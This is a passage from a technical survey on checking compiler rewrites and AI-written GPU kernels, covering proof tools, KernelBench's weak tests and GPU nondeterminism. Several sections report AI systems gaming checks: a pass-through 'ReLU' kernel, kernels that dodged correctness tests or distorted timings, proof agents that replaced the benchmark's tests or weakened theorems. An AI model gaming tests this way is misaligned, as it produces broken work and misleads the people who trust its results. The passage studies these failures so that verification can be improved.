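One of the algebraic rules in Necula's validator replaces E + 0 with E. This is right for integers but wrong for floating point, which has two zeros. When x is −0.0, the sum x + 0.0 is +0.0, while the rewrite returns −0.0. A tolerance test passes this rewrite because the two zeros differ by nothing. But a later step that computes 1/x gets +∞ from one and −∞ from the other. (Replacing x − 0.0 with x is correct.)

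Few programmers care about the sign of a zero, and compilers let them say so with "fast-math" flags. LLVM attaches these flags to individual floating-point instructions. Each flag adds to what the original program allows, which makes more rewrites valid:

| LLVM flag | What it allows | A rewrite it makes valid |
|---|---|---|
| `nsz` | A zero result may have either sign | x + 0.0 becomes x |
| `nnan` | A result of NaN counts as poison | x − x becomes 0.0 |
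| `reassoc` | The compiler may regroup operations | (a + b) + c becomes a + (b + c) |

Replacing x − x with 0.0 is incorrect when x is infinite unless the `nnan` flag is set, because ∞ − ∞ is NaN. The flag makes the original return poison for that input, so the replacement may return any value, including 0.0.

Like Icing's extension of CakeML, `reassoc` puts no limit on the error. It also makes checking harder, because the validator has to show that the rewrite's result is one of the results the original program permits. There are 34,459,425 ways to add up ten numbers two at a time, and a kernel may add thousands. Checking equality over the real numbers avoids this problem but ignores rounding.

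Only flags on the original make a check more lenient. If an agent puts `reassoc` on its own rewrite, the rewrite can produce several results, and the original has to allow all of them for the check to pass.

### Proofs written by language models

A proof by induction can cover any number of loop iterations, and a single proof can cover numbers of every width. Solvers like the one Alive2 uses don't produce such proofs, but a proof assistant can check them. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool in which GPT-5.5 writes the proof in Lean.

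Trivet limits what the language model has to prove. An ordinary program first states the theorem in Lean and splits it into cases according to where undefined behavior could arise. The program itself proves the cases where the original function triggers undefined behavior. In the remaining cases, the model only has to show that the two functions return equal values and that the rewrite adds no undefined behavior. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks any it proposes. Trivet accepts a proof only if it passes Lean's proof checker, has no gaps, uses only standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both functions unchanged. The last condition rules out the weakened theorems that Rinard's agent sometimes produced.

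In one of the loop examples, the original divides n by a and then repeatedly subtracts b, counting the subtractions in q. The rewrite divides n by a · b in one step. For n = 47, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop runs like this:

| Subtractions done (q) | x | q + ⌊x / 4⌋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column never changes, because each subtraction raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1. When x drops below b, ⌊x / b⌋ is 0, so q equals the answer, ⌊47 / 12⌋ = 3. The model has to find this unchanging quantity and prove that it stays the same. The proof covers every input and any number of iterations.

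Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites in the team's collection and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. Proofs for correct loop-free rewrites took 11 minutes on average and cost about $1.50 each. When the same model wrote whole proofs without the prepared outline, it completed 26 fewer, and its proofs of correct loop-free rewrites cost about nine times as much.

The one failure involved a rewrite that replaces a loop adding x to a total n times with x · n. The rewrite is wrong when n is 0 and x is poison, because the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not find this case in its five attempts. The failure is fairly harmless, since Trivet reported no verdict instead of accepting the rewrite.

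Trivet handles only integers, with no support for floating point or memory, and its loop rewrites have to remove the loop entirely. It can't check a kernel, which needs floating point, memory and loops that remain after the rewrite.

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, which checks translations from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It covers more of a realistic program, including arrays, memory allocation and loops on both sides. Nobody has defined the behavior of C and Rust in the same formal terms, so the tool compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares the results. The two languages also store the same data differently. A C function might receive an array as a pointer and a length, while Rust keeps it in a record that also holds a capacity. The proof relates both forms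 to one abstract list and shows that each step changes the list in the same way. The team proved the parts common to all programs in advance, and an AI agent proves the rest in Rocq.

The team had a language model translate 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, and then ran R2C2 on the results:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Real translation error | 3 |
| False counterexample | 23 |
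| Failure, because of an unsupported feature | 7 |

One of the real errors would be very hard to find by testing. The C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, and the program processes only three characters. The Rust version makes the same mistake with the length but goes through the whole string, runs past the end of its array and stops with an error. The other two errors concern what happens when the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues say those translations may be acceptable.

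The 23 false counterexamples arose because the tool compares compiled code. In most of them, the C program overflows a signed integer. C leaves this undefined, so any translation would be correct for that input. But the C compiler had turned the overflow into wraparound, which the Rust program then had to match. Nearly nine in ten of the tool's counterexamples were false for reasons like this, so a person has to review them.

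Weaker checks gave more false alarms here. An earlier tool, VERT, combines random testing with a search limited to 14 loop iterations. It reported false counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct. Many came from impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length.

R2C2 took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 per translation on average. The median was 13 minutes and $1.09, but one program with a triple-nested loop took more than five hours and cost $44. In a separate test on a 312-line image compression library, the proof for reading files took 12.6 hours and the proof for writing them took 7. At the average rate, proving 500 candidates one after another would take eight days and cost about $1,450. An agent that searches through hundreds of kernels would therefore do better to test them all and prove only the one it selects.

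If the winner keeps changing, the time it takes to update a proof also matters. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents prove in Lean that the compiled code of 35 real Ethereum contracts refines a readable specification. These contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. The proofs for nine of the larger contracts took 6 to 35 hours each, and four of the nine needed no human input after the first prompt. After a change to one contract's source code, an agent repaired the proof in under 2 hours, compared with 18 for the original.

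To rely on R2C2's result, users have to trust Rocq, the formal definition of LLVM IR, and the team's models of about 100 library functions. To conclude anything about the original C and Rust code, they also have to trust both compilers.

### A language model in place of the compiler's backend

In the Triton language, the programmer describes a kernel's computation on blocks of data, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among threads, when to synchronize them, and which PTX instructions to use. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) replaces this part of the compiler with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model reads a Triton kernel and writes PTX, then revises the code using test results and timings until it has spent its budget, which was at most about $15 per kernel.

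Every candidate has to pass randomized tests with inputs chosen to provoke overflow, underflow and loss of precision. Its outputs have to match those of the Triton version within a tolerance. The team also checked whether the model was translating the code or just recognizing familiar kernels. They gave it a matrix multiplication that subtracts each product instead of adding it, and a kernel named ReLU whose comments specified GELU, a different function. In both cases the model followed the code.

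On twelve common kernels and ten from recent research papers, the results ran at between 0.83 and 3.34 times the speed of tuned Triton code. The team then added a stricter requirement for five kernels. Besides passing the tests, a candidate had to pass Volta, the checker by Driscoll and colleagues that proves kernels equal over the real numbers. Speeds on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, relative to Triton, were:

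| Kernel | Tests only | Tests and Volta |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector multiplication | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| FlashAttention | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Convolution | 1.35 | 0.77 |

The proof requirement made matrix multiplication more than four times slower, because Volta didn't support the newer instructions that make recent GPUs fast. Costa and colleagues then added many of these instructions to Volta. The extended version accepted the model's unrestricted code for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones. But the code that users have to trust grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and the team doesn't claim the extension is sound, so a pass from it is weaker evidence than a pass from the original Volta.

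The kernel with the largest speedup, 3.34 times, was not among those the extended Volta accepted, so only tests support its correctness. The extended checker still can't handle kernels that branch on their input data or that let several threads update one memory location with atomic instructions. It also rejects some correct optimizations that rely on how numbers are stored as bits. For example, positive floating-point numbers sort in the same order as their bit patterns read as integers, so a kernel can find the maximum of a list with a fast integer instruction after adjusting for negative numbers. A checker that treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers can't verify this, because real numbers have no bit patterns.

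## KernelBench and the kernels that passed its tests without being correct

Most AI-written kernels are checked only with tests, and many of those tests are based on KernelBench's. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks to measure how well language models write fast GPU kernels. The tasks cover 100 single operations (such as matrix multiplication), 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 whole model architectures. For each task, the language model gets a PyTorch reference implementation and has to write a faster replacement.

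The test program generates five random inputs of one fixed size, runs both programs on them and compares the outputs. It also times each program over 100 runs and divides the average times to get a speedup. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) gives the original tolerance as 0.01, both absolute and relative. A later version of KernelBench tightened it to 0.0001 for FP32.

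### What five random inputs can show

Ouyang and colleagues chose to test each kernel on five inputs after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Of these, 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. Of the other 69, 50 matched the reference on every input and 19 failed on every input, whether the test used 5 inputs or 100, so the extra inputs changed no results. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) describes the same pattern in kernels for Huawei and Google chips, and concludes that a few random tests are generally enough.

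A mistake in the formula usually affects most of the thousands or millions of numbers in each input, so it shows up in every test. But the tests miss a mistake that affects only negative numbers if the generator produces only numbers between 0 and 1, as it does in the standard KernelBench tests.

Suppose a kernel is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that the generator can produce. It passes $n$ independent tests with probability

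$$(1-p)^n.$$

Five passes therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of $p$ above 45%. A hundred passes lower this threshold to 3%. Neither bound applies to inputs that the generator never produces.

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. A kernel that returns its input unchanged therefore passes a test that only uses inputs between 0 and 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had submitted a kernel like this, with a measured speedup of 374 times. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes another task, relu(x − 2), which is 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so a kernel can pass without reading its input. The researchers asked an AI model to find flaws in generated kernels and write tests for them, then checked the tests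 by hand. They concluded that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding more inputs or using different kinds of input would expose more faulty kernels among 838 published AI-written CUDA kernels. Five ordinary random inputs exposed faults in 177 kernels, and 32 ordinary inputs exposed faults in 179. When the 32 inputs instead included zeros and extremely large or small numbers, they exposed faults in 309.

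### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels and an evolutionary search keeps the fastest ones that pass the tests. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations and published an archive of more than 17,000 kernels. Other engineers reran some of them within about a day and found that one kernel with an advertised speedup of 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI apologized and explained that its system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

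Sakana corrected its claims and later released robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions, and a system in which language models also screen the kernels for mistakes. Shah and Shrestha object that such screening has its own error rate, which someone would have to measure separately. They also audited 213 kernels that the Sakana archive marks as correct. Setting precision aside, 43 (20.2%) failed at least one check, mostly because they didn't work at other input sizes. Only one returned wrong values at the original size, so this part of the archive is more reliable than the episode might suggest.

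Other AI systems have written kernels that exploit other gaps in the benchmark. Some call the library routine they were supposed to replace, some read an answer that the reference implementation left in memory, and some distort the timing measurements. KernelBench's developers have fixed several of these problems, but wrote that "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge".

### A softmax that returns only zeros

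An honest mistake can get through just as easily. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined the updated KernelBench, with the tighter tolerance of 0.0001. Its softmax task uses rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1. Each $e^{x_j}$ is then at least 1, so the sum of a row is at least 393,216, and every output satisfies

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} \le \frac{e}{393{,}216} \approx 0.000007.$$

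The correct output values are far below the tolerance, so a kernel that fills its output with zeros passes. The test also accepted a kernel with a missing barrier, a kernel that never wrote half of its outputs, and a kernel that stored every result one place too far right. Shorter rows or larger inputs would make these errors visible.

The same test rejected a kernel that Martínez and Sorensen had proved correct. They use Kuiper, a framework that checks a proof about a kernel before translating it into CUDA. The kernel multiplies a matrix by a vector, adding about a million products (2²⁰) from left to right for each output. Its results differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5.

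If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each sum is about 262,144. The test then allows an error of about 26. FP32 numbers of that size lie 1/32 apart, so an addition near the end of the sum can be off by up to 1/64, and a million such errors can add up to 53.5. PyTorch adds in a different order and loses less. Martínez and Sorensen replaced the running total with Kahan summation, which keeps track of the part that each addition loses. The difference fell to about 0.03, or one gap between neighboring numbers, and the kernel passed. (They describe the outputs as being of order one, but a difference of 0.03 would have failed the test if that were so.)

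Whether this counts as a false rejection depends on how "the same" is defined. The kernel is equal to its reference over the real numbers, which is all that Kuiper's proof guarantees for sums, but it was much less accurate than PyTorch, and the test correctly detected that.

Five AI-written Triton kernels for matrix multiplication, none of them proved correct, failed for a different reason. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton by default multiplies FP32 numbers in TF32, a faster format that keeps only 10 of the 23 fraction bits. The kernels failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed at 0.001. With full FP32 multiplication, they passed at 0.0001 but ran more slowly.

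### How many accepted kernels are wrong

Shah and Shrestha tried to measure how common such failures are. They took 2,638 AI-written Triton kernels from a public training set that records a speedup for each one, which implies that its own tests had accepted them. Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which apply to these kernels. Here are five of them:

| What the kernel has to do | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels checked |
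|---|---|---|
| Return NaN and infinity wherever the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Match the reference on random and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other input sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an FP32 running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Return identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |

62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check. Shah and Shrestha put most weight on the 39.5% (1,043 kernels) that would fail at any tolerance. These kernels crashed, gave different results on the same input, reused memory that still held an earlier output, or returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity.

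Missing NaNs and infinities account for most of the 39.5%. Without the check for them, that figure falls to 8.7%, and the 62.1% falls to 42.9%. For example, a ReLU kernel that uses CUDA's standard maximum function returns 0 when its input is NaN, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. Hiding the NaN can be harmful because it is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong. But the kernel is correct for every ordinary number, so "broken" is a strong word for it.

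The standard KernelBench test, with its original tolerance, accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected 14 that the verifier accepted. A checker that was merely stricter would seem to produce this same pattern, since it would reject more kernels and accept few that the looser one refuses. Shah and Shrestha argue instead that such a checker would disagree in both directions. Their manual review of 31 disputed kernels is better evidence. They judged 16 clearly broken and 8 wrong only under a tighter tolerance, and set aside 7 as outside the audit's scope.

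The headline numbers in other audits also depend on what the kernels were supposed to do. *KernelMutate* (Li et al.) ran further tests on 548 kernels that had passed on five random inputs, and found FP32 faults in 136 (24.8%). Another 362 failed only in FP16 or BF16, nearly always because they couldn't run on inputs in those formats, which their developers may never have promised to support.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, examined six existing test programs, or versions rebuilt from published descriptions. The team audited 716 kernels and reached a verdict on 569. Depending on the test program, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels with a verdict failed the audit. Most failed because they called a library routine for work that the audit's rules required the kernel to implement itself. This matters for judging whether a model can write kernels, but the output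 is still correct. In the two main collections, only 4.0% to 10.1% of the accepted kernels had faulty outputs. The test programs also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

*KernelBench-Verified* keeps the input sizes fixed and adds three versions of each input, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested seven models, with five independent attempts per problem and no feedback. The extra inputs affected 11.6% of problems. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average, but most of this drop came from letting PyTorch also use TF32.

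These audits suggest that between 4% and 25% of accepted kernels return wrong values, not counting hidden NaNs, unsupported formats and library calls. Much of that range comes from how extreme the test inputs are.

### How far better tests go

Shah and Shrestha think that a few checks that need no numerical tolerance would close most of the gap between passing the tests and being correct, with modest overhead. They propose checking how a kernel handles NaN and infinity, whether repeated runs on the same input give identical bits, and whether the kernel works at other input sizes.

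The case for varying input sizes is strong. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) presents a test program that varies them and compares each output with an FP64 reference. In a trial on 24 kernels, the program caught all 9 that had been planted with the kind of mistakes language models make, and it passed the 15 correct ones.

One of the nine was a softmax kernel that processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two. If the row is shorter than the block, the kernel has to fill the empty places with −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The faulty version fills them with 0, so each one adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every output should be 1/3, but the kernel returns 1/4. The kernel is correct for a row of 256 numbers, which leaves no empty places. The faulty kernel failed 6 of 10 tests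 at awkward sizes and none of 10 at regular ones.

Sarkar's stronger claim, that the standard test passes all nine faulty kernels, is doubtful. One of them drops a factor of 0.5 from the GELU function, which doubles every output, and a test with a tolerance of 0.01 should catch that. Li and colleagues reran an extended version of the collection for *KernelMutate*, and even an adapted five-input test caught all ten faulty kernels.

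An FP64 reference can also help set the tolerance. *KernelAudit* (Li and colleagues) runs the reference in both FP32 and FP64 on the same input and allows the kernel an error of about four times the difference between the two, with a minimum of 0.00000001 plus 0.00001 times the size of the output. For the softmax task above, the allowance would be roughly 0.00000001. The all-zero kernel is typically off by 0.0000025, so it would fail by a wide margin. The proved running sum would still fail, because its allowance would be about 3 and it is off by as much as 53.5.

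Several kernel-writing systems already use stricter tests. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a sequence of checks that covers 8 to 10 input configurations, three number formats and extreme values, and requires three runs to agree bit for bit. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a tool that compares all of the GPU's memory after each run, so it can also detect a kernel that writes outside its own output.

These tests take little compute compared with proofs. The full suite in Li and colleagues' *KernelMutate* used about 65 GPU-hours for 838 kernels, under five minutes each. But extreme inputs can cause false rejections. In the rerun of Sarkar's collection, the full suite flagged 7 of 16 supposedly correct kernels, all on numbers close to the largest that FP32 can hold. Li and colleagues couldn't determine whether these failures reflected real faults.

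### Rare races and repeated selection

A kernel with a race condition that rarely changes the output can pass all of these tests. If the race corrupts one run in a million, a test that runs the kernel 100 times has a 0.01% chance of catching it. A training job that runs the kernel 60 times per step for 100,000 steps runs it six million times and has a 99.8% chance of at least one corrupted result.

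NVIDIA's race detector, Racecheck, flagged the softmax kernel with the missing barrier, even though that kernel had passed KernelBench. However, Martínez and Sorensen note that Racecheck covers only shared memory, so it can't detect races in global memory. It also reported races in some of NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication kernels, which Martínez and Sorensen suspect were false alarms.

Tests are also unlikely to catch a kernel that misbehaves only on a few specific inputs. Other mistakes come from rounding. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had AI agents attempt proofs about FP32 arithmetic for 30 KernelBench problems. The researchers report that this exposed faults in kernels that pass conventional tests and would also be proved correct over the real numbers.

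Searching for the fastest kernel makes any remaining gap in the tests more serious, because the search favors kernels that skip work. The test's error rate on kernels in general therefore no longer applies to the one chosen for use. Feedback makes this worse, because an agent that sees its test results can adjust later kernels to fit the test.

One remedy is to retest the best kernel on inputs the search did not use. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that reruns each new best kernel on unseen input sizes and extreme values. Of the kernels it retested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed, although all of them had passed the official tests. This remedy works only while the second test stays separate from the search. That system reports failures to the program controlling the search, so over many rounds the search can adapt to the second test too.

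A much stricter test can also leave few kernels to choose from. For *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues used each test program to pick one kernel for each of 232 tasks. The six existing programs found a kernel for 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1% to 40.5% of their picks broke the audit's rules, including its rule against library calls. Only 62 of the 232 tasks had a kernel that passed the audit. Reviewers checked 61 of those 62 kernels and found one faulty.

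Martínez and Sorensen conclude that AI-written kernels should come with proofs. They had agents write and prove Kuiper kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single operations. For 14 of these, the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the other 86, it covers only the formula over the real numbers. Early on, these agents repeatedly took shortcuts too. They submitted programs that called the PyTorch reference or bypassed the proved kernel, and they replaced KernelBench's test with their own tests, which used hand-tuned tolerances. Martínez and Sorensen had to ban these tricks explicitly, and they still had a person review every solution before accepting it.

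## When the same kernel gives different answers on the same input

On a GPU, the reference can produce several different outputs for the same input, but the tests in the previous section compare a rewrite with the reference's output as if there were only one.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained how this happens in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token before choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

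The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so one such change can alter the rest of the text.

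### How batch size changes a sum

Language models normally generate text without any operation whose result depends on which GPU thread finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, it got identical bits every time. This is evidence against the usual explanation for differing answers, which was that threads finish, and therefore add their numbers, in an unpredictable order.

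The variation came from other users. A server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on traffic, and its kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Suppose a kernel has to add up the row 10⁸, 1, −10⁸, 1 in FP32, where numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. In a large batch there are enough rows to keep every core of the GPU busy with a row of its own, so one core adds the whole row from left to right. In a batch of one, most cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits the row between two cores and then adds their results:

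| Batch | Order of additions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large | ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸) + 1 | 1 |
| One request | (10⁸ + 1) + (−10⁸ + 1) | 0 |

(The exact answer is 2.) Each order gives the same result every time, so the server is deterministic if we count all the requests in the batch as its input. A user sees only their own request, and for that user the answers vary.

Real matrix multiplications behave the same way. The lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by as much as 1,669. This is an extreme case, because the individual products were as large as a million and mostly canceled out.

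### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel sums each row in the same order regardless of batch size. In a typical language model, three operations sum long lists and need such a kernel: RMSNorm (which rescales a list of numbers by its root mean square), matrix multiplication and attention.

For RMSNorm, the simplest solution is to give each row to one core, which leaves some cores idle when batches are small. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiles one configuration and uses it for every shape, so the kernel always cuts the matrices into blocks of the same size and never splits a sum between cores. This kernel runs at about 80% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

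Attention is harder because a model writing a new token may have to combine information from thousands of earlier tokens for a single request, which would be very slow on one core. Ordinary kernels split this work into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. They might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. The lab instead fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the kernel always splits those 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many other requests there are.

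With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to a smaller model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. The lab blames much of the remaining slowdown on code that nobody had optimized yet. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of the SGLang serving engine built on these kernels.

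### Identical runs and changed settings

Batch size is one of several sources of variation, most of which matter only when the setup changes. In the table, "identical runs" means runs of the same compiled program on the same GPU with the same inputs and settings.

| Source | What changes | Can identical runs differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | The order in which threads add to a shared total | Yes |
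| Split reductions | The number and size of the partial sums | Only if the kernel combines them atomically |
| Batch size | How the kernel splits its sums, and which instructions it uses | No |
| Library choice and automatic tuning | Which kernel runs | No, unless the tuning runs again |
| GPU model | The kernel and the arithmetic inside the chip | No |
| Vendor | The compiler, the math functions and the chip | No |
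| Compiler or library version | The order of operations in the compiled code | No |

Atomic additions let many threads add to one memory location without losing contributions, as can happen in a data race, but the additions occur in whatever order the threads arrive. In language models, they appear mostly in the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients used to adjust the model during training. *DASH* (2026) explains that the kernel divides the earlier tokens among the cores, so each core has only part of the gradient for the token that attends to them. The cores usually combine their parts with atomic additions. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that kernels of this kind gave bit-identical results across repeated runs on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

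cuBLAS guarantees bitwise-identical results across runs only when the library version, GPU architecture and number of cores stay the same, according to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. Automatic tuning, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, is another source of differing results. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same tuning search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same version on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When the team repeated the search on a single GPU, the choice changed for 1 of the 9 because two versions were almost equally fast.

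Cooper and colleagues also ran three language models on four sets of problems at temperature zero. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. One model's standard prompt includes the current date, so its input changed when a test run continued past midnight. This caused apparent hardware differences in up to 37.6% of problems until the team held the date constant.

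Differences between vendors can be larger. For *Testing GPU Numerics*, Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) generated thousands of short random programs and ran them on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. In one program, rounding 1.6 × 10⁻¹²⁵ up to the next whole number gave 0 instead of 1 on the NVIDIA GPU. The program then divided by this number, so it returned infinity on the NVIDIA GPU and about 10⁻³⁰⁶ on the AMD one.

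About 0.5% of the FP32 comparisons gave different results with fast-math optimizations off, and 88% did with them on. The paper's overall figure of 9% averages over five optimization levels and counts both runs in each comparison. These programs use far more extreme numbers than AI models do, and the two compilers' fast-math settings are not equivalent, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary kernels. Still, they suggest that a kernel tested on one vendor's GPUs needs to be retested on another's.

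### Reproducing the arithmetic of a tensor core

Tensor cores, the parts of NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices, don't follow the standard rules for adding floating-point numbers one by one, and NVIDIA doesn't fully document what they do. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out the tensor cores' rules by experiment in *Hawkeye* (2026). To find out which products a tensor core adds together first, they gave one group of products large values that cancel and all the others tiny values. If the chip adds the group separately, the large values cancel and the tiny ones remain in the sum. Otherwise, the tiny ones are lost when added to the large ones.

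On the A100, a tensor core adds the running total and the first eight products in one step, then adds the remaining eight products in a second step. The H100 adds all sixteen in one step and keeps one more bit. Both cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

The extra bit can change a result. Take the sum

$$65504 + 0.001 - 65504 + 0.001.$$

The leading bit of 65,504 is worth 2¹⁵. The team found that the last bit the A100 keeps alongside it is worth 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195, so each 0.001 is lost and the result is 0. The last bit on the H100 is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the chip keeps 0.00098 of each 0.001 and the result is about 0.00195. Badash and colleagues use the same sum as an example but report 0 for the L40S and 0.0020 for the A100. They also found that the L40S and A100 add in the same way, so the 0.0020 may come from an H100.

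Running on an ordinary processor, their simulator reproduced the results of 100,000 random block multiplications bit for bit. An auditor could use it to check a GPU's work without changing the kernel. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes the simulator 41 to 53 seconds, while an H100 at its peak speed would need about 0.14 milliseconds in BF16. The simulator also doesn't cover attention or other vendors' chips.

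### When identical bits are a meaningful requirement

To require identical bits, we need a reference that always gives the same output for the same input. If the reference uses atomic additions, its output can differ between runs. If its order of operations depends on the batch size, a rewrite may match it for a single request but not for a batch of 32. So before requiring identical bits, we have to specify the order of operations as part of the reference, including how it depends on batch size and hardware.

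A refinement check avoids this problem because it allows a rewrite to choose one order of operations where the reference leaves the order open, even if the two never produce the same bits in a test.

Some kernel tests, including Shah and Shrestha's, run the rewrite several times and require bit-identical output. This check doesn't need a deterministic reference, and it can expose a data race. But it would reject the standard backward pass of FlashAttention, which people use to train large models. It would also accept a kernel whose results change with batch size if the test keeps the batch size fixed.

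### The cost of fixing the order

Deterministic kernels range from slightly faster than nondeterministic ones to about a third slower. *FlashAttention-4* describes a deterministic mode in which the cores wait their turn to add to the gradient, and reports that it reaches at best 85–90% of the normal speed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese large language model, describes a method in which each core writes to a separate buffer and the kernel then adds up the buffers in a fixed order. *FLAMIA* (2026) measured how determinism affects speed for standard attention and for grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values.

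NVIDIA says its library for sums offers three levels of determinism. The lowest uses atomic additions. The default adds numbers in a fixed tree and gives the same bits each time it runs on the same GPU. The highest groups numbers by size into a fixed set of bins and gives the same bits on every NVIDIA GPU.

| Operation | Extra time for determinism |
|---|---|
| Backward pass, FlashAttention-3 (measured by *FoldAttention*) | 24% |
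| Backward pass, FlashAttention-4 (measured by *FoldAttention*) | 19% |
| Backward pass, *FLAMIA*, standard attention | 5–12% |
| Backward pass, *FLAMIA*, grouped-query attention | 20–34% |
| Backward pass, *FoldAttention*'s own kernel | 1% |
| Large sums with the same bits on every GPU (NVIDIA) | 20–30% |

The 1% comes from a kernel whose sum doesn't depend on the order of the additions, so the cores never have to wait for each other. It is also 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic kernel in the comparison. In *TurboPairFormer* (2026), a protein-folding system, the deterministic backward pass is faster than some atomic versions and slower than others. Much of the slowdown from determinism therefore seems to depend on how well the kernel is designed.

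Getting identical bits on different GPU models rules out more optimizations. Cooper and colleagues built matrix kernels that avoid tensor cores, automatic tuning and atomic additions, and that decide how to split a sum based only on the shape of the matrices. The kernels' outputs matched bit for bit on all three GPUs. When the team ran whole models, across twelve combinations of model and problem set, only one problem still gave different text, because of an attention kernel they had not replaced. The new kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier method that also computes in FP32. But they do not use tensor cores, which, according to Badash and colleagues, do some calculations at least ten times faster than ordinary cores.

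If an AI agent's kernel must match the original output bit for bit, the agent can't use any rewrite that regroups a sum, even a correct one. It can still move data more efficiently, or combine several operations into one kernel if each sum keeps its order. The advantage of this requirement is that any difference in the output shows that the agent changed more than it was allowed to.

### Setting the tolerance from the reference's own variation

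The other remedy is to measure how much correct results vary and accept a rewrite whose results stay within that range. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, note that little evidence supports the usual fixed tolerances, so a measured range would be an improvement.

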